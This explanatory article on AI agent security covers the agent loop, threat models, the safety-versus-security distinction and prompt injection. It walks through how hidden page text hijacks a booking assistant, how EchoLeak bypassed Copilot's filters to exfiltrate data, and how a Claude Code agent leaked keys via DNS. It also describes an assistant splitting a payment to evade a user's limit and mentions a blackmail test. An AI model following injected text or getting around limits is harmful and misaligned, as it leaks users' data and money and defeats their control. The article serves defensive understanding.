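# Security of AI agents: where safety, security and politics meet in deployed language-model systems

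## What is a deployed AI agent, and what is there to protect?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions in several steps towards a goal. On its own, the model only turns text into more text, but the software can open a web page, edit a file, send an email or pay a bill when the model outputs a command to do so. Companies sell agents that write programs, answer customers and process invoices, and in 2026 several of them released agents that run errands for individuals. An agent is deployed once people use it with real accounts, files and money.

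Definitions of "agent" differ. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (LLM means large language model) after collecting 211 definitions on Twitter. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* emphasises that an agent directs its own process, whereas older automation follows a script. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of thirty prominent agents, uses criteria that are easier to check. Among other things, a product had to reliably make at least three tool calls by itself from a general instruction and be able to change something outside the conversation. A search assistant that only fetches and summarises pages would not qualify. The Index also warns that words like "choose" and "pursue", when applied to agents, are shorthand for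 computation and do not imply intention or consciousness.

### One errand, step by step

An AI personal assistant might be able to use its user's email, calendar, web browser and payment card. The user could ask it to book a table for six near the office on Friday evening, pay the deposit and let the other guests know. Real products now come close to this. *Google Gemini Can Now Call Businesses and Complete Purchases on Users' Behalf* (Giret, 2026) reported that Google's chatbot Gemini became able to phone businesses and pay for purchases on 17 November 2026, for users in the US. Google's *Put Gemini to work for you* describes how Gemini arranged a car-service appointment by calling two dealerships at once and finding a free slot in the user's calendar.

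Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, set out the mechanism for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The same loop would serve for the dinner:

1. The scaffold, which is the ordinary software around the model (many engineers call it a harness), assembles a text from the developer's instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request.
2. The model reads this text and produces either a final answer or a tool call, meaning a request that the scaffold carry out an action. The first tool call here might ask for Friday's calendar entries.
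3. The scaffold runs the call and adds the result to the end of the text.
4. The model reads the longer text and produces its next output: a web search, perhaps, then a request to open one restaurant's page, then a payment.
5. The loop stops when the output contains no further tool call, only a message to the user.

The model produces text, the scaffold acts on it, and the outcome comes back as more text, so the model never touches the calendar or the card directly. Codex resends the whole conversation history with each request so that OpenAI's server doesn't have to store it.

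The text that the model reads at each step is its context window. The window has a maximum length, and Bolin notes that an agent could exhaust it by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. To prevent this, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, a step called compaction. If the user mentioned at the start that one guest has a shellfish allergy, the model can still read that detail after compaction only if the shorter version includes it.

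The context window matters for security because it holds instructions and data side by side. The developer's standing instructions to the model, known as the system prompt, normally come first. In OpenAI's format, each message has a role, and the roles have an order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. The roles guide the model, but it still reads everything as one stream, which includes the restaurant's web page once the assistant opens it. Prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, exploits this mixing.

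An agent's short-term memory consists of the earlier steps of the conversation. Willison suggests that the most promising way to add long-term memory is to give the agent extra tools for it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes long-term memory as a record of knowledge and past actions that the agent often searches by meaning, rather than with the predefined queries a conventional database needs. The dinner assistant might keep a note that the user prefers to sit outdoors. It might also keep a false note from a malicious email, which would remain in memory after the task ended.

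Permissions determine what an agent may do with its tools. Anthropic lets users of its model, Claude, set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so a user can let the agent read the calendar freely but require approval for every invitation it sends. How reliable a rule is depends on what enforces it. A line in the system prompt that forbids spending more than 100 dollars works only if the model follows it, whereas a payment service can refuse larger charges whatever the model does. Codex uses both kinds of rule. It runs commands in a sandbox, a closed-off area that restricts what they can do, and also describes those restrictions to the model in a message in its context. But the sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, and Bolin says explicitly that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits. In consumer products, it can be hard to tell which kind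 of rule applies. Google offers a "hard spending cap" and adds that Gemini "is designed to stay within your budget", which could describe either kind.

### Why an agent's mistakes are different

If a chatbot recommends a restaurant that closed last year, the user may notice before acting on the advice. The assistant, working from the same wrong information, pays the deposit. Staufer and colleagues likewise distinguish chatbots, which often do harm when a person acts on their output, from agents, which can do harm directly. Some of these actions are easy to reverse. The user can delete a calendar entry but cannot take back an email that five guests have read, and recovering a payment depends on the recipient and the card company. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) counts irreversible changes among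 the main dangers of giving a model real privileges.

Developers have built some of this into their products, but unevenly. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* describes a personal agent that Anthropic released as a research preview in October 2026. Claude Duet asks before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything. It does not trade securities or move money between accounts, even if the user approves. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that some browser agents asked for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. Perplexity's Comet, an AI browser, did not ask for approval at such steps once it had a task.

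Ordinary software, such as a booking website, runs steps that a programmer wrote beforehand. An agent works out the steps as it goes, from a task given in everyday language that leaves much unsaid, such as how close a hotel must be to count as "near the office". Anthropic gives the example of an agent that submits receipts from a business trip. The company's system flags a hotel charge as too high, and the agent, which does not know the limit, asks the user whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again. It then changes its plan based on what it reads in the policy. This ability to adapt makes agents useful for messy tasks, but it also means that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions to test, since some depend on documents that the agent has not yet opened and that strangers may have written.

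Kim and colleagues rate agents on seven dimensions, from least to most flexible, and argue that more flexibility generally gives attackers more ways in. The dinner assistant is at the flexible end of at least five: it reads arbitrary outside content, can access any private information in the inbox, chooses its own steps, changes things in the world and keeps memory across sessions. Making it less flexible would make it safer but also less useful.

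### What the assistant could lose

Computer security traditionally sorts losses under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those allowed to have it. An inbox holds medical letters, password-reset links and other people's secrets, and an agent with access to it can leak them. *Agentic AI Security* (Datta, Nahin and colleagues, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a mid-2025 flaw in which emails containing specially written text could cause Microsoft's Copilot to send out sensitive data without the user clicking anything.

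Integrity means that data and actions remain as the authorised person intended. For a model alone, this is fairly narrow. In a presentation for NIST, the US standards institute, Vassilev described an integrity violation as causing incorrect model output. For an agent, the definition must also cover an altered calendar, a false memory or an unauthorised message sent under the user's name. Availability means that the system works when its user needs it. An attacker could stall the assistant, or the assistant could carelessly delete the user's mailbox.

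Money deserves its own entry, although it could fit under integrity. The assistant can pay the wrong party or pay too much. It can also run up a bill just by working, because each call to the model costs money. *Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain et al., 2026) includes attacks of this kind in its tests under the name "denial of wallet".

An agent also affects people who never signed up to use it. The five guests have their addresses, and perhaps their whereabouts on Friday, in the assistant's context window. The restaurant holds a table because of a message from a machine. Google says that Gemini discloses at once that it is an AI when it phones a business, and that businesses can opt out of such calls. Website owners are often in a weaker position because, as Staufer and colleagues observe, they may have no relationship with the agent's developer and no way to negotiate terms. One response is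 to block the agent. An e-commerce company blocked Meta's personal agent, Muse, from its shopping site shortly after launch, citing privacy and security risks, as The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reports.

### A threat model for the assistant

Calling the assistant "secure" means little without specifying against whom. A threat model states what is to be protected, from whom, and what that party can do. According to the OECD's summary, NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks describes an attacker by goals, by capabilities and access, and by knowledge of the system. Kim and colleagues classify attackers by how close they are to the agent when they attack, and their three classes also apply to the dinner assistant.

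| Attacker | Way in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Content that the assistant reads as it works, or a tool from a third party | A restaurant review with hidden instructions; a page that gives a false account number for deposits |
| Someone who can shape the request | The user's own input | A ready-made prompt that the user copies from a forum, with an extra instruction inside |
| Insider | The model or the stored memory | A backdoor from training; a planted note that a stranger's address belongs to the user's accountant |

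The false account number contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would miss it, and the money would still go to the wrong account.

Kim and colleagues consider the outsider the most constrained attacker and a highly realistic one, and the insider the most dangerous but less practical. A sensible threat model for the assistant therefore starts with the outsider. In one such model, the things to protect are the contents of the mailbox, calendar and memory, the money on the card, the user's good name in outgoing messages, the guests' details, and the assistant's ability to do its work. The attacker is anyone who can send the user an email or a calendar invitation, or publish a page that the assistant may open. This attacker knows how the product works and can practise on a copy of it, but cannot alter the model, read the context window directly or break into the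 company's servers. The threat model also assumes that the user, the company and the card network are trustworthy. Any of these assumptions can fail. For instance, a defence that relies on the user's approval fails if someone steals the unlocked phone.

### How the research area formed

Attacks on machine learning are older than chatbots. Much of the research in the 2010s concerned image classifiers, programs that label pictures. A change too slight for a person to see could make a classifier give the wrong label. The NIST taxonomy still has a branch for such predictive systems, and a newer one for generative models that covers prompt injection and the security of agents. Once chat models spread, people began to look for jailbreaks, inputs by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Datta and colleagues trace how others adapted an automated search for jailbreak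 strings to attacks on agents. In an early public demonstration of prompt injection in September 2022, Riley Goodside told GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore that direction and print a taunt, which the model followed. Willison (2022) discussed the example the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Later that week, he wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat older attacks such as SQL injection, which smuggles commands into a database query, but had no reliable solution to this one.

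Research on AI agents gathered pace from 2023, when, according to Hossain and colleagues, systems such as AutoGPT moved past the proof-of-concept stage. Staufer and colleagues found that more than twice as many papers mentioned AI agents in 2025 as in 2020 to 2024 combined, and that 24 of the thirty products they examined first appeared or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. Reviews differ on whether research on defences has kept up with research on attacks. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 3.9 on attacks for every one on defences, while Kim and colleagues reviewed 128 papers from nearly the same years and found 51 attack methods and 60 defence methods. The two teams searched for and selected papers differently, so neither ratio represents the whole field. Meanwhile, OpenAI presented its personal agents, called "dots", on 29 September 2026, as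 CBS News reported in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. By November, Meta and Google were also offering personal agents. Shivam's *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* describes them as handling email, travel and purchases with limited human intervention.

Most of this work begins with an attacker, as a threat model does. But suppose an assistant sends the deposit for Friday's restaurant booking to the wrong account, and nobody yet knows why. Someone may have planted the account number on a page the assistant read, so one question is whether the agent can be attacked. The model may instead have confused two restaurants with similar names, in which case we need to know whether it can do harm unprompted. Either way, a restaurant has kept a table empty and five guests are standing outside. None of them chose to deal with an AI agent, so we also need to ask whom its use affects.

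## How do AI safety and AI security differ, and when does an agent raise both?

Most researchers would call the misdirected deposit a safety failure if the assistant confused two restaurants, and a security failure if a stranger planted the account number. The user loses the same amount either way, but the remedies differ, since training the model to tell restaurants apart would not stop a stranger from planting an account number.

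Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by whether the harm is intended. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as a system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations while preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability. A security problem therefore needs an asset, a vulnerability and an adversary. Their examples of adversaries are hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders.

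They illustrate the difference with a message, *m*, that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt it, so she attaches a checksum, CRC(*m*), a short number calculated from the message by a public rule. Bob applies the rule to the message he receives and compares the two numbers. If they differ, the message changed on the way. This works against noise but not against Eve, who can rewrite the message and calculate a new checksum to match. Against her, Alice needs a message authentication code, MAC(*m*, *k*), which also depends on a secret key, *k*, that only she and Bob hold. Without the key, Eve cannot produce the right code for her altered message.

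International bank account numbers (IBANs) contain check digits that work like Alice's checksum. They catch a mistyped number, but a fraudster's account number also has valid check digits, so they would not have kept the deposit from the stranger.

### Four differences and two formulas

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares the fields on four dimensions, including intent and what each field protects. Safety work traditionally protects the outside world from the system, while security work protects the system from outside harm. This difference helps explain a dispute about jailbreaks. Critics point out that the bomb-making advice a jailbroken model gives is often naive and impractical, so little harm follows. A security researcher can accept that and still count the jailbreak as a failure, because someone broke a guardrail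 that was supposed to hold. The same weakness may matter far more in a later model with more dangerous knowledge.

The threat models also differ, in that safety researchers mostly study accidents and faults, whereas security researchers assume an opponent. Qi and colleagues recommend judging a safeguard separately against accidents and against attacks. For example, training a model to refuse harmful requests reduces accidental harm, even though jailbreaks get around it. They also acknowledge a grey area, since some people give a chatbot hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's Tay in 2016.

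The third dimension is how researchers frame the problem mathematically. Qi and colleagues describe it in words, which translate into two formulas. For safety, the task is to find

$$\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\,L(s,x)\,]$$

Here $s$ is a design of the assistant, including its model, scaffold and permissions, and $x$ is a situation it may meet, such as a request together with the emails and web pages involved. The natural distribution $D$ describes how often each situation arises in ordinary use. The loss $L(s,x)$ measures the harm that design $s$ does in situation $x$, which can include the harm of failing to do the job. $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}$ averages the loss over situations drawn from $D$, and $\min_s$ selects the design with the lowest average.

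For security, an attacker gets to move:

$$\min_{s}\; \max_{a\in A}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\,L(s,a(x))\,]$$

Here $a$ is an attack, $a(x)$ is the situation after the attacker has altered it, and $A$ is the set of attacks that the threat model allows. The term $\max_{a\in A}$ selects the attack that does the most harm to a given design, and the designer wants the design for which that harm is smallest.

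In an example from Qi and colleagues, ordinary use triggers a fault once in a million times, but an attacker may be able to trigger it every time. If the fault costs the user 1,000 dollars, its average cost in ordinary use is a tenth of a cent per task, and a company might reasonably fix something else first. An attacker who can trigger it at will takes 1,000 dollars from every user he reaches.

The two formulas coincide if $A$ contains only the option of changing nothing. If $A$ also contains real attacks, a design's worst-case loss is at least as high as its ordinary average loss, so a low worst-case loss means a low average loss in normal use, but the reverse does not hold. The design with the lowest worst-case loss is also not necessarily the best for everyday work. An assistant that never opens email would resist every malicious email, but it would also miss the restaurant's message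 that the table is now at eight.

Both formulas depend on which cases someone chooses to include. An estimate of average loss is only as reliable as its sample of situations, and Qi and colleagues concede that rare events can still surprise a safety team with plenty of data. A worst-case result covers only the attacks in $A$, which is why security researchers put so much weight on adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence they must beat. One successful adaptive attack can discredit a defence that stopped every earlier attack.

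Governance and liability are the fourth dimension on which safety and security differ. Aviation has one set of rules and experts for aircraft standards and procedures, and another for passenger screening and cockpit doors. Regulators who write only safety rules may leave security uncovered. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk-management framework for medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to make manufacturers consider cybersecurity, and Congress legislated on the matter in 2022. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company that deployed a model with no guardrails could be liable for the resulting harm. If the company followed best practice and a user deliberately broke the guardrails, the user's act might cut the legal link between the company and the harm. They add caveats because the law is unsettled and nobody has established what counts as reasonable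 protection against such attacks.

### Rival uses of the two words

Not everyone uses "safety" and "security" this way. According to Lin and colleagues, "AI safety" became prominent from the mid-2000s as a name for work on keeping hypothetical, very powerful future systems beneficial to humanity. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, focused on accidents in machine learning and treated security as a closely related field. Qi and colleagues note that Hendrycks and colleagues later counted many security problems as part of safety.

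The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 also defines "safety" broadly, to include avoiding harmful outputs, costly malfunctions and "being used for nefarious purposes". It defines security more narrowly, as resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. Lin (2025) quotes both definitions in the talk *AI Safety vs. AI Security*.

Thacker (2023), in *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues*, reverses the order and makes AI security the overarching term. He places three things under it: alignment, which he glosses as preventing AI from killing us; safety, which he defines as preventing a model from saying harmful things; and the testing of models for safety. He also proposes three narrower kinds of security, one of which covers the theft of models and the poisoning of their data. He complains that people cannot find a research area,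 or tell what a job involves, if its name has several meanings.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes alignment, safety and security. She treats alignment, the attempt to make a system's goals and behaviour match human values, as a kind of system requirement, since it expresses what people want the system to do. Safety concerns the harm that a system may do to its surroundings, even when it meets its requirements perfectly. For example, an assistant that phones a busy restaurant forty times to get a table may disrupt the restaurant while doing exactly what its user wanted. Khlaaf argues that developers who equate safety with alignment can neglect this kind of harm. Security, for her, prevents outside agents or conditions, "often-adversarial" ones, from affecting the system in a harmful way. Because she writes "often", her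 distinction rests on the direction of the harm and does not strictly require an adversary.

Raji and Dobbe argue for a sociotechnical view of safety, which considers the people and institutions around a system as well as its code.

These differences have practical consequences. Suppose a user jailbreaks the assistant and has it write fraudulent emails. Lin and colleagues would call this a security failure, because someone deliberately defeated a protection. Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, it is a safety failure, because the system served a nefarious purpose. A funder or regulator who uses only one of these definitions may leave the problem out. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a separate programme on that. Qi and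 colleagues found "safety" 299 times in one of Meta's 2023 reports on its Llama models and "security" five times, never in a discussion of AI security. Word counts are crude evidence, but these fit the complaint that developers were testing for safety failures much more than security failures.

Translation adds to the confusion because Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both safety and security, *anquan* and *bezopasnost*. Qi and colleagues recall that the United States found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques with other countries than nuclear security techniques, because sharing the latter could reveal its own weak points. Negotiators therefore had to specify which they meant.

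The intent-based definitions seem the most useful starting point for agents because they connect a failure to the tools that might prevent it. Khlaaf's distinction is still needed, since an agent can damage other people's interests while working as intended.

### How "safety" came to cover more

The broad uses of "safety" developed gradually. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) compare them with an older definition from safety science, the discipline behind engineering standards for cars and industrial equipment. In that discipline, a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of a harm, and what is acceptable depends on the industry and the application.

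"Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. Bullying, for example, once meant repeated and intentional aggression by a stronger child. The term widened vertically to include milder behaviour, such as one-off or unintentional acts, and horizontally to include new settings, such as workplaces and the internet. Fearnley and Habli find that AI safety has widened in both directions. Horizontally, it now includes systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software, and the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction. Vertically, harm to health once meant injury or severe psychological damage, and now includes harm to emotional wellbeing. Under the old definition, a safety reviewer would ask whether the assistant might lose the user's money. Under the wider one, the reviewer might also ask whether the assistant steers bookings away from certain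 neighbourhoods, or whether the user has become anxious about planning anything without it.

Fearnley and Habli see two benefits in broadening the meaning of "safety". Assessors who consider more kinds of harm can notice how those harms interact. A broader meaning can also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If "safe" no longer has an obvious meaning, developers have to say which harms they have addressed, and for whom. But the broader meaning has also caused disputes between researchers over what belongs in the field, and it may overload assessors. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that safety now included "pretty much all values under the sun". If the term is vague, companies can also engage in "safetywashing", presenting a general improvement in a model's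 abilities as progress on safety.

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the change is good overall. The second benefit they list looks weaker than the first, because a wider term makes it necessary to specify which harms one means but does not ensure that anyone will. When nobody does, the result is the vagueness they count as a drawback. Narrowing also has drawbacks. When the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the Center for AI Policy warned in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) of a potentially dangerous loss of scope, and experts told Axios, in *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), that a narrow approach could leave out concerns such as bias.

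Definitions of AI safety can differ in the harms they cover and in the causes they cover. Concept creep, as Fearnley and Habli describe it, concerns harms. Including malicious use in safety widens the range of causes. Lin and colleagues narrow the causes but still include a wide range of harms, such as bias and existential risk.

### Three things that could go wrong with the assistant

Suppose the user asks the assistant to clear out old drafts of the dinner invitation, and it deletes a folder of tax papers with a similar name. Nobody attacked the assistant or wanted the papers gone, so this is a safety failure under Lin and colleagues' definition. It is also one under Khlaaf's, because the system harmed something its user values. A saboteur could have caused the same loss, so someone has to reconstruct what the assistant read and did to determine whether there was an attack.

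If similar folder names reliably confuse the assistant, anyone who can get a folder with a chosen name into the user's shared storage may be able to cause the deletion on purpose. Lin and colleagues describe in general terms how a safety flaw can become a security risk in this way, and the one-in-a-million example shows why a low accident rate is little reassurance once an attacker knows about the flaw.

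In another case, the assistant reads a stranger's email telling it to forward the tax papers, and it forwards them. This is a security failure, because the sender intended it and the papers lost their confidentiality. It is also a safety matter. Qi and colleagues describe a chain in which an attacker compromises a protected property of the system, which is a security breach, and the system then harms people around it, which is a safety problem. Lin and colleagues add that a model's excessive trust in what it reads, which makes the attack easier, may itself be an alignment problem. Intent still distinguishes the security part of this case from the safety part.

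The third case is harder. The user has told the assistant never to pay more than 100 dollars without asking. The restaurant wants 150 dollars within ten minutes, and the user does not reply. The assistant secures the table by making two payments of 75 dollars, an idea it did not get from any email or web page.

Lin and colleagues would file the split payment under safety, because they list "misaligned objectives" among non-malicious failures and their adversaries are all people or organisations. But the definition requires a harmful outcome, and there may not be one. The user might even be pleased, although a limit that the assistant can get around offers little protection the next time. It is also unclear what "unintended" means here, since the user intended both the booking and the limit, and the assistant made the booking by getting around the limit. Researchers do not agree on whether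 such systems have intentions at all, let alone whether this one intended to evade the rule, and the user needs a working limit before they do. In his talk, Lin draws intent as a spectrum from pure accident to targeted attack, with negligence in the middle. The split payment has no obvious place on it, because nobody was careless in the ordinary sense and the behaviour fitted the rule too well to resemble a random fault.

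The more serious difficulty is that knowing whether anyone intends harm no longer tells us which tools to use. Alice's checksum fails against Eve less because Eve is malicious than because she can respond to the check, which noise cannot do. An agent working towards a goal can respond to a check as well. If a payment fails, the refusal enters its context window, and the model's next output may be an attempt to pay another way. Past failure rates are then a poor guide, because a new limit or a more capable model can change which workarounds the agent finds. The case calls for some of the caution one would apply to an attacker, even though there is none. It is not purely hypothetical, as Lin's list of failures includes a 2025 test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail.

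The safety tools Lin and colleagues describe include operational constraints, oversight and emergency shutdown as well as error statistics, and all of these additional tools could apply here. Their classification can therefore stand, but it does not follow that a problem without an adversary needs only tools built for accidents.

Khlaaf's criterion works better in this case and requires no view about the model's intentions, but the result depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the system is the whole assistant, an unauthorised payment is harm the system does to its surroundings, and so a safety problem. If the system is the payment service, the model is part of the surroundings, and the same payment is a security problem.

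### Can one block the action and ignore the cause?

A security engineer might reply that the classification does not matter. If an action is forbidden, the software around the model should block it, whether the cause is a mistake, a hostile email or an ingenious plan. That software could move deleted files to a bin for thirty days, refuse to send attachments to unknown addresses and cap daily spending. None of these measures would require knowing why the model made the request. A stronger version of this position is that a system's guarantees should never depend on trusting the model.

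The reply is largely right about the moment of action, when nobody has time to investigate, but it depends on someone having written the right prohibitions. A payment service that refuses any charge above 100 dollars would have allowed both 75-dollar payments. The rule has to cover the total, and then perhaps payments through a second card or a friend's account. Whoever writes it must search for loopholes much as they would against a human opponent, even though the cause of the agent's behavior no longer matters.

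Many kinds of action that can cause harm are also ones that users normally want. Users sometimes ask an assistant to delete a folder, and booking at a new restaurant can mean paying a deposit to an unfamiliar account. Blocking all such actions would make the assistant useless, but blocking only the wrong ones requires knowing what the user meant. Requiring the user's approval helps if the user notices that, for example, the account number is wrong.

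Blocking actions regardless of cause is a good way to limit damage, but the cause still needs to be diagnosed afterwards because it determines the remedy. In Lin's talk, dangerous medical advice could result from biased training data, which calls for better training and alignment, or from a prompt injection, which calls for validating and filtering inputs. The cause also affects how soon the failure is likely to happen again and, on Qi and colleagues' account, possibly who is liable.

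### What the fields have borrowed, and where they conflict

Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, came to AI safety from security. Qi and colleagues observe that early red teaming of language models seldom used the attacks security researchers would have tried. Instead, developers collected examples of harmful requests and trained models to refuse them, which amounts to reducing average loss over a fixed set of examples. Qi and colleagues recommend that testers state whether they are testing against careless users or determined attackers, since a good result against one is little evidence of how the system will do against the other.

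Security, in turn, has gained from safety work. Almost all major commercial language models rely on alignment training as a core guardrail against misuse. Lin and colleagues point out that methods for explaining a model's behaviour can also help detect manipulation. Security teams now have safety mechanisms to protect as well, because an emergency stop is of little use if an attacker can disable it.

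Some of the methods AI researchers have borrowed from other fields have not worked well. Khlaaf criticises researchers for adopting methods without the assumptions behind them. Failure modes and effects analysis, a technique from hardware engineering, relies on parts that break at random and at measurable rates, whereas software fails because of its design. She also argues that threat modelling is better suited to protecting a system than to finding harms the system might cause. For example, a threat model for the assistant could cover the user's mailbox and card in detail but omit the harm to the restaurant that kept a table empty.

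Safety and security sometimes conflict. Adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks to teach it to resist them, can lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Qi and colleagues cite evidence that resistance to attacks can also trade off against robustness to natural changes in the data. An assistant trained to distrust email might ignore more of the hostile instructions it receives, but also more of the genuine changes of plan.

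The fields also disagree about partial protection. A line in the system prompt that tells the assistant to double-check folder names might prevent most accidental deletions, but a determined attacker might defeat it in minutes. A safety team would keep it because it lowers the average loss. A security team would be right not to rely on it, but its weakness against attackers is not a reason to remove it. Qi and colleagues make the same point about watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated text. Watermarks can help people recognise such text in ordinary use even though a capable attacker can remove them.

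It is harder to decide how open developers should be. Lin and colleagues note that transparency helps people find faults and build justified trust, but can also expose weaknesses. A developer who publishes how its assistant deleted the wrong folder helps other developers avoid the same mistake. If the developer has not yet fixed the fault, an attacker can also learn from the report which folder name would trigger it.

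## How do outsiders take control of an agent?

All agents mix instructions and data in the context window, and most attacks on them exploit this weakness. Some attacks instead exploit a fault in a single product, for example when a particular folder name confuses one assistant.

Older computer systems had a similar problem, and engineers solved much of it by keeping instructions and data apart. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, gives examples. An operating system can mark a region of memory as writable or as executable, but not both, so data that arrives from outside cannot run directly as a program. A database can accept a query with blanks, and whatever later fills them cannot change the query. Language models have no equivalent separation. Developers can put markers around a web page and train the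 model to ignore instructions between them, but only that training enforces the markers, and persistent attackers have kept finding ways around it.

Complete separation would also make agents less useful. An assistant that books through a restaurant's website has to follow the site's directions about which form to fill in, and a programming agent has to learn from documentation that strangers wrote. Web browsers have a similar problem when a page loads a script from another site, but the browser can identify the address the script came from and confine it. An agent often can't tell who wrote a sentence in its context window or limit what that sentence leads it to do.

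### Jailbreaks and injections

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to defeat the developer's rules. In a prompt injection, the attacker's text competes with instructions from someone else, usually the user.

Kim and colleagues call an injection direct when the attacker can add text to the user's own input, as with the prompt copied from a forum. Many people also use "direct prompt injection" for a user's attempt to override the system prompt, which overlaps with jailbreaking. An injection is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a calendar invitation. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For* and demonstrated it on real applications, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

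Indirect injection is the most serious of these for a personal assistant because it lets the attacker use the user's own permissions to harm them. The attacker doesn't need to have an account with the service or contact the assistant, and the user may never see the text that caused the damage.

### The dinner booking, hijacked

Suppose an attacker publishes a page of restaurant recommendations for the user's part of town. Human visitors see menus and opening hours, but the page also contains a paragraph in white text on a white background. It describes a fake booking procedure that requires a recent bank letter as proof of identity.

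1. The assistant searches for a table for six and opens the page. It can do so because it has permission to read any website. If it could read only a few established booking services, the attack would end here, though the assistant would also miss restaurants that those services do not list.
2. The scaffold converts the page to plain text, which removes the colours. The hidden paragraph now looks like all the others.
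3. The model's next output is a tool call that searches the mailbox for bank letters. The user gave the assistant the whole mailbox so that it could find the guests' addresses. With access only to the contacts list and Friday's calendar, it could still have done its job, and this search would have failed.
4. The letter enters the context window. The attacker has nothing yet.
5. The model requests an email to the "booking office" with the letter attached. If sending needs approval, the user may notice that a restaurant should not want a bank letter. If the user has set email to "always allow", the letter goes out.
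6. The assistant books a table and reports success. If it can also write to long-term memory without approval, the page may have planted a note for next time.

Blocking email at step five would not be enough, because the assistant could put the account number in the address of a web page it requests from the attacker's server, which can record every address requested. An assistant that can browse freely can therefore also send data out. Checking each action separately could easily miss the attack, since reading a page, searching the mailbox and sending an email are all normal steps in arranging a dinner.

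### EchoLeak and the Claude Code leak

Aim Labs, a security research team, discovered EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by email. Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving material from their mailboxes, files and Teams chats. A single email from outside the company could expose anything in Copilot's context window, including earlier conversations and retrieved documents (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). The attack was "zero-click", but the victim still had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. To make this more likely, Aim Labs wrote a long email with sections on common office topics, from staff induction to leave of absence.

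The attack had to get past several Microsoft safeguards. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, but the instructions in the email were addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Copilot removed links to outside sites, but its filter missed one way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that would forward requests to any other address. Copilot's answer could therefore include an image whose address contained the stolen data, and the browser would request the image automatically.

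According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, which reflects what an attacker could have taken. Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

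Aim Labs sold protection against such attacks, so Ravia's claim that EchoLeak was the first practical attack on a language-model application should be treated with some caution. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a 2024 attack on the same Copilot that also started with a malicious message and stole private data, though that attack required the user to click a link and EchoLeak did not.

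Ravia calls the general weakness an "LLM scope violation". Someone outside a company isn't authorized to read its files, but their email can cause a model that has access to fetch them. He compares this to a program with few privileges getting a more privileged program to open files on its behalf.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts a leak in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that exposed developers' secrets. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read a file of API keys, the passwords that programs use to identify themselves to online services. The agent then ran "ping", a command that checks whether a server is reachable. A computer has to look up a server's name before contacting it, and an attacker who controls the directory for that name receives the lookup. The agent put a key inside the name, so the lookup carried the key to the attacker.

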